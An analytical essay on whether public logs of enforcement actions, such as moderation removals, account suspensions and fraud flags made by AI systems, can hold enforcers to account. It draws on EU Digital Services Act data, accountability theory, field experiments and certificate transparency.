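# Public action logs as a way to hold AI enforcement systems to account

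## What a public action log is and which decisions it would cover

A public action log is a record with one entry for each enforcement action, which anyone can read without the enforcer's permission. Enforcement actions include removing a post, suspending an account, issuing a traffic ticket and stopping a benefit payment on suspicion of fraud. The enforcer may be a person, an organisation or, increasingly, software. Supporters hope that researchers, journalists, the people affected and anyone else who does not work for the enforcer will use these logs to find errors and abuse and get them corrected.

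Take an invented case. A photographer runs her business through a social media account. While travelling she logs in from a new city, changes her password and rewrites her profile. The platform's software treats this combination as a sign that someone has hijacked the account, and suspends it within seconds. No employee looks at the case. The entry for that suspension in a public action log might look like this:

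| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of decision | 3 March 2026 |
| Action | Suspension of the account |
| Account type | Business |
| Ground | Incompatible with terms and conditions |
| Category | Scams and/or fraud |
| Keyword | Impersonation or account hijacking |
| Facts relied on | "Account activity matched patterns associated with account hijacking." |
| Automated detection | Yes |
| Automated decision | Fully |
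| Countries | Portugal |

The fields follow the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical specification for the EU's public database of moderation decisions. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires this kind of structured explanation, called a "statement of reasons", for each moderation decision. The field for facts holds up to 5,000 characters, so a platform could write far more than the one sentence above. But it may not put personal data in any field. The entry therefore leaves out the photographer's name, pictures and login history, and a stranger reading it cannot tell whether her account was hijacked or she was travelling.

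### Records that look similar

People often confuse an action log with a transparency report, which gives periodic totals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), for instance, combine figures on how the company enforced its content rules with figures on restrictions under local law. The European Commission points out that the EU's mandatory common format now lets readers easily compare how many decisions different platforms took on scams or cyber violence. But in such a report, the photographer's suspension only adds one to a very large total, and readers can't examine it individually.

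An algorithm register is a list of the systems a public body uses, usually with their purpose and the data they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened early ones in 2020. A citizen can learn from a register that a welfare office runs a fraud model, but not whom the model flagged.

The enforcer's private audit trail is probably the most detailed record. It can hold the login data, the model's score, the software version and the content itself, but the enforcer decides who can read it. Engineers can make a trail tamper-evident, so that readers can detect later changes or deletions. The best-known example is certificate transparency, the public logging of the web's security certificates. However, tamper evidence protects only people who have access to the trail.

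Under the DSA, the platform must explain its decision in a notice to the affected user, as well as file the public statement. The two documents may share most of their wording, but their readers can learn different things from them. The photographer knows at once that her suspension is a mistake, because she knows where she was that day, but not whether the same thing happened to ten thousand other people. Someone with the whole log can count the suspensions for hijacking and see a sudden jump, but can't tell which of them were mistakes.

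### Moderators, fraud detectors and agents

An AI enforcer is a system in which software makes, or largely makes, the enforcement decision. Most are moderation systems, which score one post, video or advertisement at a time against a rule.

Fraud detectors combine facts about a person, an account or a business that mean little separately. Meta (2026) describes an account takeover that its system recognised from a login in a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which would look harmless to a human reviewer. Another system identified a fake shop because a real sporting-goods logo appeared beside unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Benefit agencies run similar detectors on claims, where the software may only flag a claimant and a caseworker officially makes the final decision. A log that covered only final decisions would omit the flag that started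 the process.

An agentic enforcer uses tools to investigate and act over several steps. It might open a suspicious account, search for others linked to it, check their payment details and then suspend the whole group. There is little public documentation of agents doing this. A similar system is the support assistant that Meta began rolling out globally in March 2026, which can reset a password or report an impersonator at a user's request but doesn't punish anyone. Agents make logging harder. One row with an item, a rule and an action covers most of what a moderator did, but an agent may make a mistake partway through, such as linking two unrelated accounts at the second of nine steps. An entry that records only the final suspension will hide that mistake.

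By 2026, software often removed content without human review, where earlier it had flagged content for people to check. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99 percent before any person saw it, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group. He also spoke of tools that would flag bad activity for Facebook's team. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1 percent of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. Its moderation staff for the region fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738. At Meta, language models had by June replaced about half of the year's human review requests, and the company planned to cut human review of some kinds of content by more than 90 percent by the end of the year. The Financial Times reported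 the Meta figures from insiders. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 repeated them in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) and added that people usually still handle appeals.

The share is lower across the whole EU database. The European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms in the 180 days to the start of September 2026, and 43 percent of them recorded fully automated decisions. This doesn't really conflict with TikTok's 94.1 percent, because many of the statements concern products for sale, and the database covers demotions and other restrictions as well as removals.

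### False positives and precision

A false positive is an action against someone, such as the photographer, who did not break the rule. Precision is the share of actions that were correct. If software suspends 100 accounts and 90 of the owners had broken the rule, there are ten false positives and precision is 90 percent.

TikTok reported that 97.6 percent of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. That leaves 24 wrong decisions in every thousand. If the same rate held for the roughly 98 million automated removals in the EU in the following half-year, about 2.3 million of them were mistakes. TikTok calculated the 97.6 percent figure itself, and outsiders cannot repeat the calculation without seeing the videos.

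Other figures differ widely. TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million of them, or 4.8 percent, after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. By the European Commission's count, platforms have reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally under the DSA. Neither figure measures precision. The reinstatement rate probably understates the error rate because it covers only the errors that somebody noticed, and the reversal rate probably overstates it because appeals come mostly from people who think the platform wronged them.

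Because fraud is rare, a fraud detector's overall accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose ten of 1,000 benefit claimants are cheating. A detector catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in twenty of the 990 honest claimants, or about 50 people. An agency could describe this system as 95 percent accurate, but only nine of the 59 people it flags cheated, a precision of about 15 percent.

Averages can also conceal a group for whom the system barely works. According to EFF's summary of documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta, algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time. Meta's precision was in dispute again in November 2026. Employees told the Guardian that the new AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that they should leave up. The company answered that in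 its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans while finding 10 percent more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays both accounts. They could both be true if the systems improved on average but got worse in some languages. Checking this would require individual cases, sorted by language, with the posts attached.

Even a perfect log records only the actions the software took, not the violations it missed. An enforcer can raise its precision, the share of its actions that are correct, by acting less often, and the log alone would show that gain but not any resulting increase in missed violations.

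### From an entry to a correction

A log produces accountability only if the enforcer records the action, someone reads the entry, the reader can tell that the action was wrong, and someone with power then responds.

The enforcer normally writes its own log entries, so recording depends on it. The Commission instructs platforms to resubmit any entry that does not receive a confirmation code, because that entry is not in the database. A log is complete if every action appears in it. Readers cannot judge completeness from the log alone, because a missing entry leaves no trace there. They need to cross-check the log against a second record of the same actions.

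The 3.8 billion statements in 180 days come to about 21 million a day, which is too many to read one by one. The European Commission offers each day's statements as downloadable files, so in practice readers have to run a program over them or draw a sample. If a town logs only a few hundred camera tickets a month, one determined resident could read every entry.

The process often fails because outsiders cannot tell that an action was wrong. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) note in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that the EU's statements contain only metadata, with no direct link to a particular user or piece of content. Even a formal mandate does not guarantee access to the material. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and platforms out of court, so its reviewers have a named complainant and a specific decision to examine.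 Yet it complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of account-suspension cases, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply the content it needs for an independent review. If its reviewers cannot judge a suspension, someone who has only the public entry is unlikely to be able to.

Finally, somebody has to act on the finding. The 30 percent reversal rate means that platforms undid about 50 million decisions, so correction on a large scale is possible. But the right to challenge a decision belongs to the user whose post or account it affects. A researcher who finds the photographer's entry suspicious can publish an article or write to a regulator, but neither obliges the platform to reopen the photographer's case. Affected users face obstacles too. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let people on Facebook and Instagram effectively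 challenge moderation decisions, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

Losses at each stage multiply. Suppose an enforcer wrongly suspends 1,000 accounts and logs 900 of them. Outsiders examine one entry in ten, or 90, and have enough information to recognise the error in a third of those, or 30. The enforcer corrects half of these, or 15. Logging all 1,000 suspensions would add fewer than two corrections, while giving readers enough detail to recognise two-thirds of the errors they examine would double the total. These numbers are invented, but the EU database is roughly similar, with billions of entries and no content. A few recognised errors may also expose a faulty rule, and repairing it could help all 1,000 people, including those whose entries nobody read. Much of the case for public logs rests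 on finding such patterns.

### What to publish, and whether to start there

Some people want every entry published with a way to find the original material. The Romanian digital rights group ApTI came close to this in its response to an EU consultation on the database, which asked for filtering and downloads by country, legal ground, type of content and the item's URL. A URL would let readers see the item if it is still online. Open publication also lets people read the entries without approval, and problems may be spotted by someone an approval scheme would not have thought to include. The objection is that publication can violate privacy. A URL can identify the user, and an entry that links a named person to suspected fraud or child abuse can do more harm than the original action, especially if the action was a mistake.

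One compromise, known as restricted access, is to publish redacted entries and give the detail to approved readers such as vetted researchers or auditors. The DSA roughly follows this model, with a public database free of personal data and separate provisions on access for researchers. The weakness of this model is that approved readers can struggle to get access. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier research that found substantial barriers to putting the DSA's researcher access provisions into practice. In October 2025, the Commission also preliminarily found that both TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data.

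Others would put appeals and limits on the system itself before any log. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, July 2026) makes eight recommendations on behalf of EFF. Automated tools should help human moderators, not replace them. Users should be able to appeal and explain the context, and human moderators should decide those appeals promptly. Companies should disclose when and how they use automation, and regularly audit their systems for bias, with particular attention to low-resource languages, vulnerable communities and conflict zones. They should also hold outside vendors to the same principles and publish assessments of how their moderation affects human rights. Governments should not pass laws that in effect require automated moderation, or dictate technical and design choices to favour or disfavour particular expression.

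None of the eight calls for a public entry for each decision. EFF also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, a civil-society standard under which companies should automate removals and suspensions only when they have high confidence in the quality and accuracy of the process. These priorities suit the photographer, because having a person read her appeal within a day helps her more than a row in a database. They do less for people who never appeal, perhaps because they do not know that they can. EFF's bias audits could catch errors that nobody appeals, but the companies would be auditing their own systems.

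## What theory and experiments predict about publishing decisions

An enforcer can publish its decisions without having to answer to the people who read them. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), written to provide a test for whether European institutions were accountable, draws this distinction by defining accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

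The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist. Consequences include fines and bad publicity, which ruined the career of the former European commissioner Edith Cresson after allegations of nepotism. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually exposes mismanagement and leaves parliament to put pressure on the minister. Some scholars consider reporting and debate enough for accountability, but Bovens also requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only supplying information.

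By this test, a public action log is not yet accountability. Bovens treats transparency as a prerequisite for accountability, because open records can give a forum the information it needs but don't guarantee that any forum will look. In the suspended photographer's case, the law requires the platform to file an entry, but the platform addresses it to nobody in particular, and readers have no right to ask which "patterns" the software matched. A newspaper that checked the log every week and called the platform about odd entries would be much closer to a forum, even without legal powers.

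In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed eighteen policies that force organisations to publish facts, such as nutrition labels, school report cards and corporate financial disclosure, and found them frequently ineffective or even counterproductive. The information is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it should help. When disclosure works, it works through what their Transparency Policy Project calls an action cycle, in which readers learn something new and change their behaviour, and the organisation notices and changes its own.

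Publishing information changes an organisation's behaviour only if readers react to it and the organisation responds to them, and either step can fail. Readers need information that they can understand and that fits the way they already make decisions. A shopper reads a nutrition label with the packet in hand, but few people would search millions of moderation decisions before opening an account. The organisation must care about the readers' reaction and receive it in a form its managers can use. An advertiser's threat to leave is more likely to meet these conditions than a researcher's spreadsheet. The most likely users of an action log are therefore organisations with time and a reason to look, and one of the project's design principles is to strengthen such groups. *Transparent to whom* (2018) similarly concludes that nobody can hold algorithms to account without a critical audience.

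### Citron's audit trail

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Citron designed a record for the person affected by a decision, who is the one reader who certainly has a reason to look at it. The decisions were made by software that cut off Medicaid and food stamps. Colorado's benefits system asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars, and illegally applied income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid. Programmers had in effect written new rules while translating the old ones into code. Neither Colorado's system nor a similar one in Texas recorded the facts and law behind each step, so a claimant who lost benefits could hardly challenge the result.

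Citron proposed that every such system generate an audit trail recording the facts of the case, the people who entered them, and the rule that the software actually applied in each of its "mini-decisions". The agency could then give the claimant real reasons, and a court could review them. Citron also hoped that a step-by-step record would weaken automation bias, the tendency of hearing officers to assume that the computer is right. The main objection is cost. Citron answers that the feature costs money to build but little afterwards, and that contractors would leave it out to save money unless the law required it.

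An audit trail is almost the reverse of a public action log, because it gives a few readers a lot of information about one case rather than giving everyone a little about every case. Citron did want the software's source code published, but not people's cases. With the code public, strangers could find faults like the beggar question before thousands of claimants ran into them.

Part of this argument is out of date. The Colorado system ran on rules that someone had typed in, so an audit trail could record which rule was applied. A modern moderation model learns from examples and produces a score, and its code contains no line about travellers who change their passwords. An audit trail for the photographer couldn't include a rule in Citron's sense, because there may not be one, but it could still record the new city, the changed password, the score and the threshold. That would be enough for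 her to explain what happened.

### What a reader can detect

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford dispute the assumption that people who can see a system know how it works and can govern it. They list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal, question whether anyone can ever really open a "black box", and doubt that opening it would be enough. They still sketch forms of accountability that start from those limits. For action logs, the gap between seeing a system and knowing how it works is partly mathematical.

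Suppose an enforcer makes 1,000,000 decisions in a month and gets 2 percent of them, or 20,000, wrong. It publishes the category and time of every decision. As with the photographer's entry, nothing in the file identifies the errors, and the file could have been identical if the error rate had been 20 percent.

Suppose the enforcer also lets a reader examine a random sample of 400 decisions with the content attached. At an error rate of 2 percent, eight of them will be wrong on average. The standard error of an estimated share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n the number of cases, which here gives √(0.02 × 0.98 / 400), or 0.7 percentage points. The usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 times as large, about 1.4 points, so a reader who finds eight errors can put the true rate at roughly 0.6 to 3.4 percent. This formula is a little rough with so few errors, and an exact calculation gives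 about 0.9 to 3.9 percent. The total number of decisions hardly affects the margin, so a sample of 400 would work about as well for a billion decisions.

The method has limits of its own:

- Four hundred cases cannot reliably distinguish an error rate of 2 percent from one of 3 percent. Halving the margin takes 1,600 cases.
- A language that accounts for 1 percent of decisions would contribute about four cases. Testing for a failure like the one EFF described in Arabic needs a separate sample from that language.
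- The reader has to judge well. One who mistakenly calls 2 percent of the correct decisions wrong will arrive at an error rate of almost 4 percent.
- The sample has to be random. If the enforcer picks the cases, or has left its worst decisions out of the log, the margin of error means nothing.

The sample also identifies only eight of the 20,000 people with a grievance. It helps the rest only if it exposes a faulty rule, for example if five of the eight were travellers who had just changed their passwords.

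### Gaming by enforcers and by rule-breakers

The example so far assumes that publishing the log changes nobody's behaviour, but both the enforcer and the people it polices have reasons to game the log.

Enforcers game public logs by writing vague or false entries, or by leaving entries out. A platform might put every suspension under "incompatible with terms and conditions", label an automated decision as a human one, or not file embarrassing cases. There are real examples in Europe's moderation database and in American police searches of licence-plate cameras. Fung and colleagues expected disclosers in general to do this, and warn that a policy must keep ahead of their efforts to find loopholes. Cryptography can expose some deletions and later changes, but it can't fix vague entries.

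Rule-breakers can read a log to learn what gets caught. If entries state that the software suspended accounts because one device opened three of them within an hour, a fraudster will open two. Citron accepted a version of this worry, allowing that public safety might justify keeping the code of the American "No Fly" system secret. Fraudsters already learn from their own suspensions, but a log would also let them learn from everyone else's.

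Publishing detailed reasons stops an enforcer from using a stock phrase to avoid explaining its decisions, but the same detail can help fraudsters evade detection. This is a much smaller problem for a rule against posting nudity, which everyone is supposed to know, than for a fraud detector whose signals work only while they are secret.

### Audits and open meetings in Indonesian villages

Olken ran a large randomised test of whether outside checking changes behaviour, using village road projects in Indonesia in 2003 and 2004. The setting is far from AI enforcement, but the roles are similar. A village team spent public money and reported its spending, and other people tried to find out whether the report was true.

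*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports an experiment in 608 villages that were about to surface a road. Before construction began, 283 of them learned that the government's audit agency was certain to audit the project, compared with the usual chance of about 4 percent. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Separately, some villages received 300 or 500 written invitations to the meetings where the project team accounted for the money, and others received invitations with an anonymous comment form attached. Invitations mattered because Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend uninvited, and the village head could otherwise fill the room with supporters.

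To measure theft, Olken needed a second record to compare with each village's reported spending. Engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken also built four short test roads to learn how much material disappears when nobody steals any. He defined missing spending as the gap between what the village reported and the engineers' estimate of what the road had cost.

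| Treatment | Missing spending without it | With it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7% | 19.2% | 8.5 points lower |
| Invitations | 25.2% | 23.0% | 2 to 3 points lower, not significant |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% | 22.8% | 1.5 to 2.5 points lower, not significant |

These figures cover the main items in the roads. The audit effect is not quite significant at the conventional 5 percent level, but becomes significant when culverts, retaining walls and other small works are included. Olken's overall estimate is a drop of about eight percentage points. The auditors always announced their results in public, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the audit from the effect of publication.

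The teams that cheated reported prices accurately, even in villages without the special audits. They hid practically all the missing money by overstating quantities, for example by claiming sand that nobody had delivered. Anyone can check the price of sand, but measuring how much lies under a road requires digging. An enforcer that wants to mislead will likewise probably log accurate dates and categories but be unreliable about the facts of the case, which readers can't see.

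The auditors reported problems in 90 percent of villages, but these were mostly paperwork faults, such as a missing receipt or an improper tender, and rarely proved theft. Still, villages that scored one standard deviation better on the auditors' administrative checklist had 5.5 points less missing spending. Even a log without content might therefore help investigators decide where to look, provided that somebody has permission to investigate.

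Some of the cheating also seems to have shifted to hiring, which the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road, compared with an average of 30 percent for all households. Olken leans towards the view that nepotism replaced theft, though relatives may also have been more reliable workers. A platform that logs removals but not quiet reductions in a post's reach could similarly avoid scrutiny by reducing reach instead.

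The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people, or roughly 40 percent, and villagers returned around 140 completed comment forms per meeting to sealed drop boxes. But villagers took serious action, such as demanding money back or replacing a supplier, at only 3 percent of meetings, and the comment forms raised that by 1.5 percentage points. The invitations did reduce missing wage money, by 14 to 22 percentage points, but had no effect on missing materials. Villagers seem, if anything, to have known more about the materials, so Olken attributes the difference to motive. Workers came to the meetings to fight for their own pay, whereas the gravel belonged to everyone. Readers of an action log would probably behave the same way, with the photographer pursuing her own suspension hard and hardly anyone pursuing a stranger's.

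*Monitoring Corruption* (2020), a working paper by Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, reanalyses Olken's data and argues that this verdict on the villagers was too harsh. It combines the two kinds of invitation and separates villages that were certain to be audited from those that were not. Where an audit was not certain, the invitations reduced missing spending by 8 to 10 percentage points, about as much as an audit did and at roughly a third of the cost. Where an audit was certain, the invitations had almost no effect, and villagers attended and complained less, perhaps because they thought the auditors were enough. I would not put much weight on the exact figures, because the reanalysis uses smaller groups and the gains came mainly where schools, rather than neighbourhood heads, had handed out the invitations. But the result raises the possibility that an official auditor of AI enforcement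 would lead journalists and users to stop looking.

Forwarding what citizens notice to someone senior is not enough either. Buntaine and Daniels (2020) tried this in Uganda. The complaints that officials did not ignore came from citizens who had learned what to expect of local government and went to it directly, which the researchers had not planned. The researchers concluded that monitoring has to make problems undeniable to the authorities responsible for fixing them. A wrongful removal is much harder to deny when the log includes the post than when it shows only an unusual number of removals in one category.

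How much of this carries over to software depends on why the audits worked. The road teams changed their behaviour in advance, since theft fell as much where auditors came only after construction as where they also came during it. Consequences mattered too. Prosecutions were rare, but village heads could lose office, and Olken estimated that only 6 percent of spending went missing in audited villages whose head faced election within two years. In software, a log could deter errors only by influencing people, such as those who set a classifier's threshold and decide how many appeal reviewers to employ. They might take more care if errors lost them customers or advertisers, or led to a fine. A log could be useful even if it deterred nobody, because a corrected rule applies to every later decision, whereas a village builds its road only once.

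### A committee whose words became public

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, is a closer parallel to publishing the reasons for decisions than the case of villagers watching over money. In 1993 the Federal Reserve agreed to release transcripts of the committee's meetings after a delay of five years. Its members were already used to public attention, but not to having their individual arguments on record.

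Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, treated the change as a natural experiment and used computational linguistics to compare what members said before and after it. Theory predicted that members would prepare better because others would read what they said (discipline) and would avoid saying anything that might look foolish (conformity). Members with short records have the most to gain or lose from the impression they make, so the researchers compared changes in their speech with changes in that of established colleagues. They found both effects, and their measure of how much members influenced one another suggested that discipline was the larger.

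Calomiris (2020) is less optimistic about the committee, arguing that its members negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, so the votes no longer reflect them. From 1957 to 2013 the Federal Reserve's governors dissented 208 times, but only four of those dissents came in the last twenty years. Presidents of the regional reserve banks cast the other 72 dissents in that later period. The drop in governors' dissents fits the timing of the release of transcripts, but timing alone doesn't show that the transcripts caused it. The presidents' words also became public, and they kept dissenting.

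Software has no individual reputation to protect, and public entries in a moderation log don't name employees, so any discipline would have to work through the company's reputation. The pressure to conform may carry over to AI enforcement more easily than discipline does. Staff who know that outsiders will read their stated reasons can choose ones that are easy to defend and discuss awkward cases elsewhere. A company can also have software write a respectable explanation for a decision made on other grounds.

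### Removal explanations on Reddit

The evidence closest to AI enforcement concerns the explanations moderators give when they remove a post. On Reddit, a site made up of communities with their own rules and volunteer moderators, these explanations often appear as a public reply under the post. The main studies are observational, meaning that nobody randomly assigned who would get an explanation.

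*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analyzed 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received an explanation for a removal had lower odds of having a later post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for automated systems. But moderators may explain removals mostly to users who seem well-meaning, and those users might have improved anyway.

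Research on onlookers is more relevant to a public log. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2024) studied 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users over 13 months in two large communities, r/AskReddit and r/science. It matched people who had witnessed an explanation of a moderation decision with similar people who had not. The witnesses later posted and interacted more. Matching doesn't remove differences that researchers can't measure, such as how interested someone already was in the community.

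Wording may also matter. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) found that the association between an explanation's wording and users' later behavior varied with the reason for the removal. For some stylistic contrasts, the pattern differed significantly between removals for spam and removals over account problems. A platform that uses one stock sentence for every removal is unlikely to get the full benefit of explaining its decisions.

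All of these studies measure what users did, and none tests whether publishing explanations made moderators more accurate. They also concern explanations that people see in a conversation, next to the removed post, rather than in a row of a downloadable file. A fall in later removals may mean that users learned the rule and followed it, or that some of them learned what the filter catches and evaded it.

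## Tamper-evident logs: certificate transparency and its adaptation to AI agents

When a browser opens a bank's website, it needs evidence that the server it has reached belongs to the bank. The server supplies a certificate, a file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to issue certificates, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name.

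Any of hundreds of certificate authorities can sign a certificate for any site. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates, including some for Google. Someone who held one of the Google certificates and could intercept a user's traffic could pose as Google without triggering a warning. Google had no list of what DigiNotar had signed, so it couldn't look for certificates in its own name. The breach led to certificate transparency, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

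Under certificate transparency, new certificates go into public logs. Domain owners can use them to find certificates they never requested, though the logs can't stop a certificate authority from signing a bad one. These logs closely resemble a public action log, since the organisation under scrutiny usually submits the entries and outsiders check them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the method in 2013 as an experimental specification, *RFC 6962*.

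### How readers check a log without trusting its operator

Readers of an ordinary database have to trust its operator not to change old entries, unless they download a full copy every day and compare the copies. Outsiders could do this with the daily files of the EU's moderation database. Certificate logs let a reader detect changes after saving a single 32-byte number.

That number is a hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

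The log's operator arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. In a log with eight entries, A to H, the operator hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four new hashes: AB, CD, EF and GH. Repeating this gives ABCD and EFGH, and a last round gives a single hash called the root. A change to any entry changes every hash above it, including the root. The operator signs the root with a private key to produce a signed tree head. The signature stops the operator from later denying that it published that root, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains.

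Suppose a reader has entry C and wants to know whether it is in the tree. She doesn't need the other seven entries, only three hashes from the log:

| Step | Reader has | Log supplies | Reader computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hash of C | Hash of D | CD |
| 2 | CD | AB | ABCD |
| 3 | ABCD | EFGH | Root |

If her result matches the signed root, C is in the log exactly as she has it. This is an inclusion proof. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, according to the documentation of Quipu-Log, a small logging project. A log of the 3.8 billion statements that the EU's database received in 180 days would need 32 hashes, about one kilobyte.

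A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose the reader saved the root, ABCD, when the log held only entries A to D. The log now supplies EFGH, and she hashes ABCD and EFGH together. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. If the operator had removed B, it could not find a value for EFGH that produced the new root when hashed with ABCD. Most consistency proofs need a few more hashes than this one, but they stay small too.

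An operator could still keep two trees, each of which passes every test on its own, and show one to Google and the other to everyone else. Laurie points out in a draft revision of the specification that readers can detect this by comparing the roots they have received, but it will go unnoticed if no one compares them.

### Why authorities log their certificates

None of these proofs helps if an authority never submits a certificate. Browser makers dealt with this by making unlogged certificates nearly useless.

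Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to a log. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the tree, typically within 24 hours. The authority includes this timestamp in the finished certificate, and the browser checks for it when a user visits the site. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, compared the documentation of Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave with their actual behaviour and found that all five enforce logging. The browsers with published rules require timestamps from at least two logs and accept logs from only seven or eight operators. Authorities have a commercial reason to comply, because most visitors' browsers would reject an unlogged certificate.

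But a timestamp is only the operator's promise to add the certificate to the tree. A dishonest operator could issue one and leave the certificate out, hiding it from the owner of the name. The browser could catch this by asking for an inclusion proof, but no major browser does so. The request would take time and reveal to the log's operator which site the user was visiting.

Treitz examined how much this matters using Tamarin, a program that searches a protocol for attacks or proves that none exist under given assumptions. If the log operators are honest, and whoever watches the logs knows which certificates are genuine, the system correctly identifies the authority that issued a false one. If the operators collude with the authority, the false certificate can stay hidden. When a certificate must carry two timestamps, an attacker needs two corrupt operators.

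Chrome partly addresses this by having browsers whose users opt in send Google a random selection of the certificates they receive, which Google then looks for in the logs. If each certificate has a probability p of being checked, and an attacker uses false certificates against n of these browsers, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 percent, an attack on 100 of these users has a 63 percent chance of being detected, while an attack on one has a 1 percent chance. The check is therefore much more likely to expose mass surveillance than an attack on a single dissident.

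Another proposal, known as gossiping, has browsers share only the signed roots they have seen. Treitz found that gossiping can prove that an operator showed different logs to different people, but can't establish whether a missing certificate was false, because the person checking never sees the certificate. The same limit would apply to a log that held only hashes of suspension notices. Readers could prove that the platform had deleted a notice, but not that the suspension was a mistake.

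### What outsiders found

The best-known success is the case against Symantec, once one of the largest certificate authorities. Outsiders searching the logs found several certificates that Symantec should never have issued. In 2017 Google decided that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates, and it finished the process in 2018. Meanwhile, Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. The browser makers were a forum in Bovens's full sense, with the power to put the authority out of business.

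A more recent case went less smoothly. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses that address for a public service that millions of devices rely on to look up the numerical addresses of websites. If a device trusted Fina, an impostor able to intercept its traffic could have read those lookups or sent the user to the wrong site. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone did so, but says it cannot reliably detect some kinds of interception. Fina said it had entered the wrong addresses during internal tests.

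The certificates were in public logs the whole time. Fina revoked nine of them before any outsider complained, five within about half an hour, so its staff evidently handled them. The other three were still valid when someone raised the alarm on the technology forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first certificate was issued.

Cloudflare ought to have been the ideal reader. It operates certificate logs itself, and runs a service that alerts customers to certificates issued in their names. It gives three reasons why it missed these:

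- Its alert system did not cover certificates for numerical addresses.
- It had not built good enough filters for its own alerts, and it manages too many names for staff to check each new certificate by hand.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all of its domains.

Even after the forum post, Cloudflare's staff misclassified two private reports. They reacted within 34 minutes to a third message, on a public mailing list. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, began blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina had revoked them all within 20 hours of the message. The correction was quick once the right people were paying attention, but before that nobody seems to have noticed the problem for a year and a half. Most website owners have far fewer certificates to watch than Cloudflare does, but also far less expertise. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy*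 (2017) describes the usual answer, which is for web hosts and other large organisations to watch the logs for their clients.

The detection also involved some luck, and Cloudflare calls it "a lucky one". Chrome, Firefox and Apple's devices didn't trust Fina anyway, and most programs that look up addresses don't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could probably have left these certificates out of the logs without anything breaking. In its explanation to Cloudflare, Fina even mentions their publication as a result of the error. Cloudflare replies that the error was signing a certificate for an address without permission from whoever controls it, and that publishing test certificates is not an error.

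### What the logs give away

A certificate contains the names of the servers it covers, so the logs publish those names too. A company that gets a certificate for payroll-test.example.com reveals that it has, or plans to have, a server of that name. Fina's twelve certificates, for example, show the names that the authority used for its tests, such as testssl.fina.hr, and its fictional customer, "TEST D.D."

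Attackers can run software that monitors the logs for new names and probes each server as soon as it appears, perhaps before the owner has finished securing it. They can also look for certificate authorities that make many mistakes. A company can hide individual names by getting a wildcard certificate, which covers everything under its domain, but it can't remove a name already in the log, because the log is designed to expose deletions.

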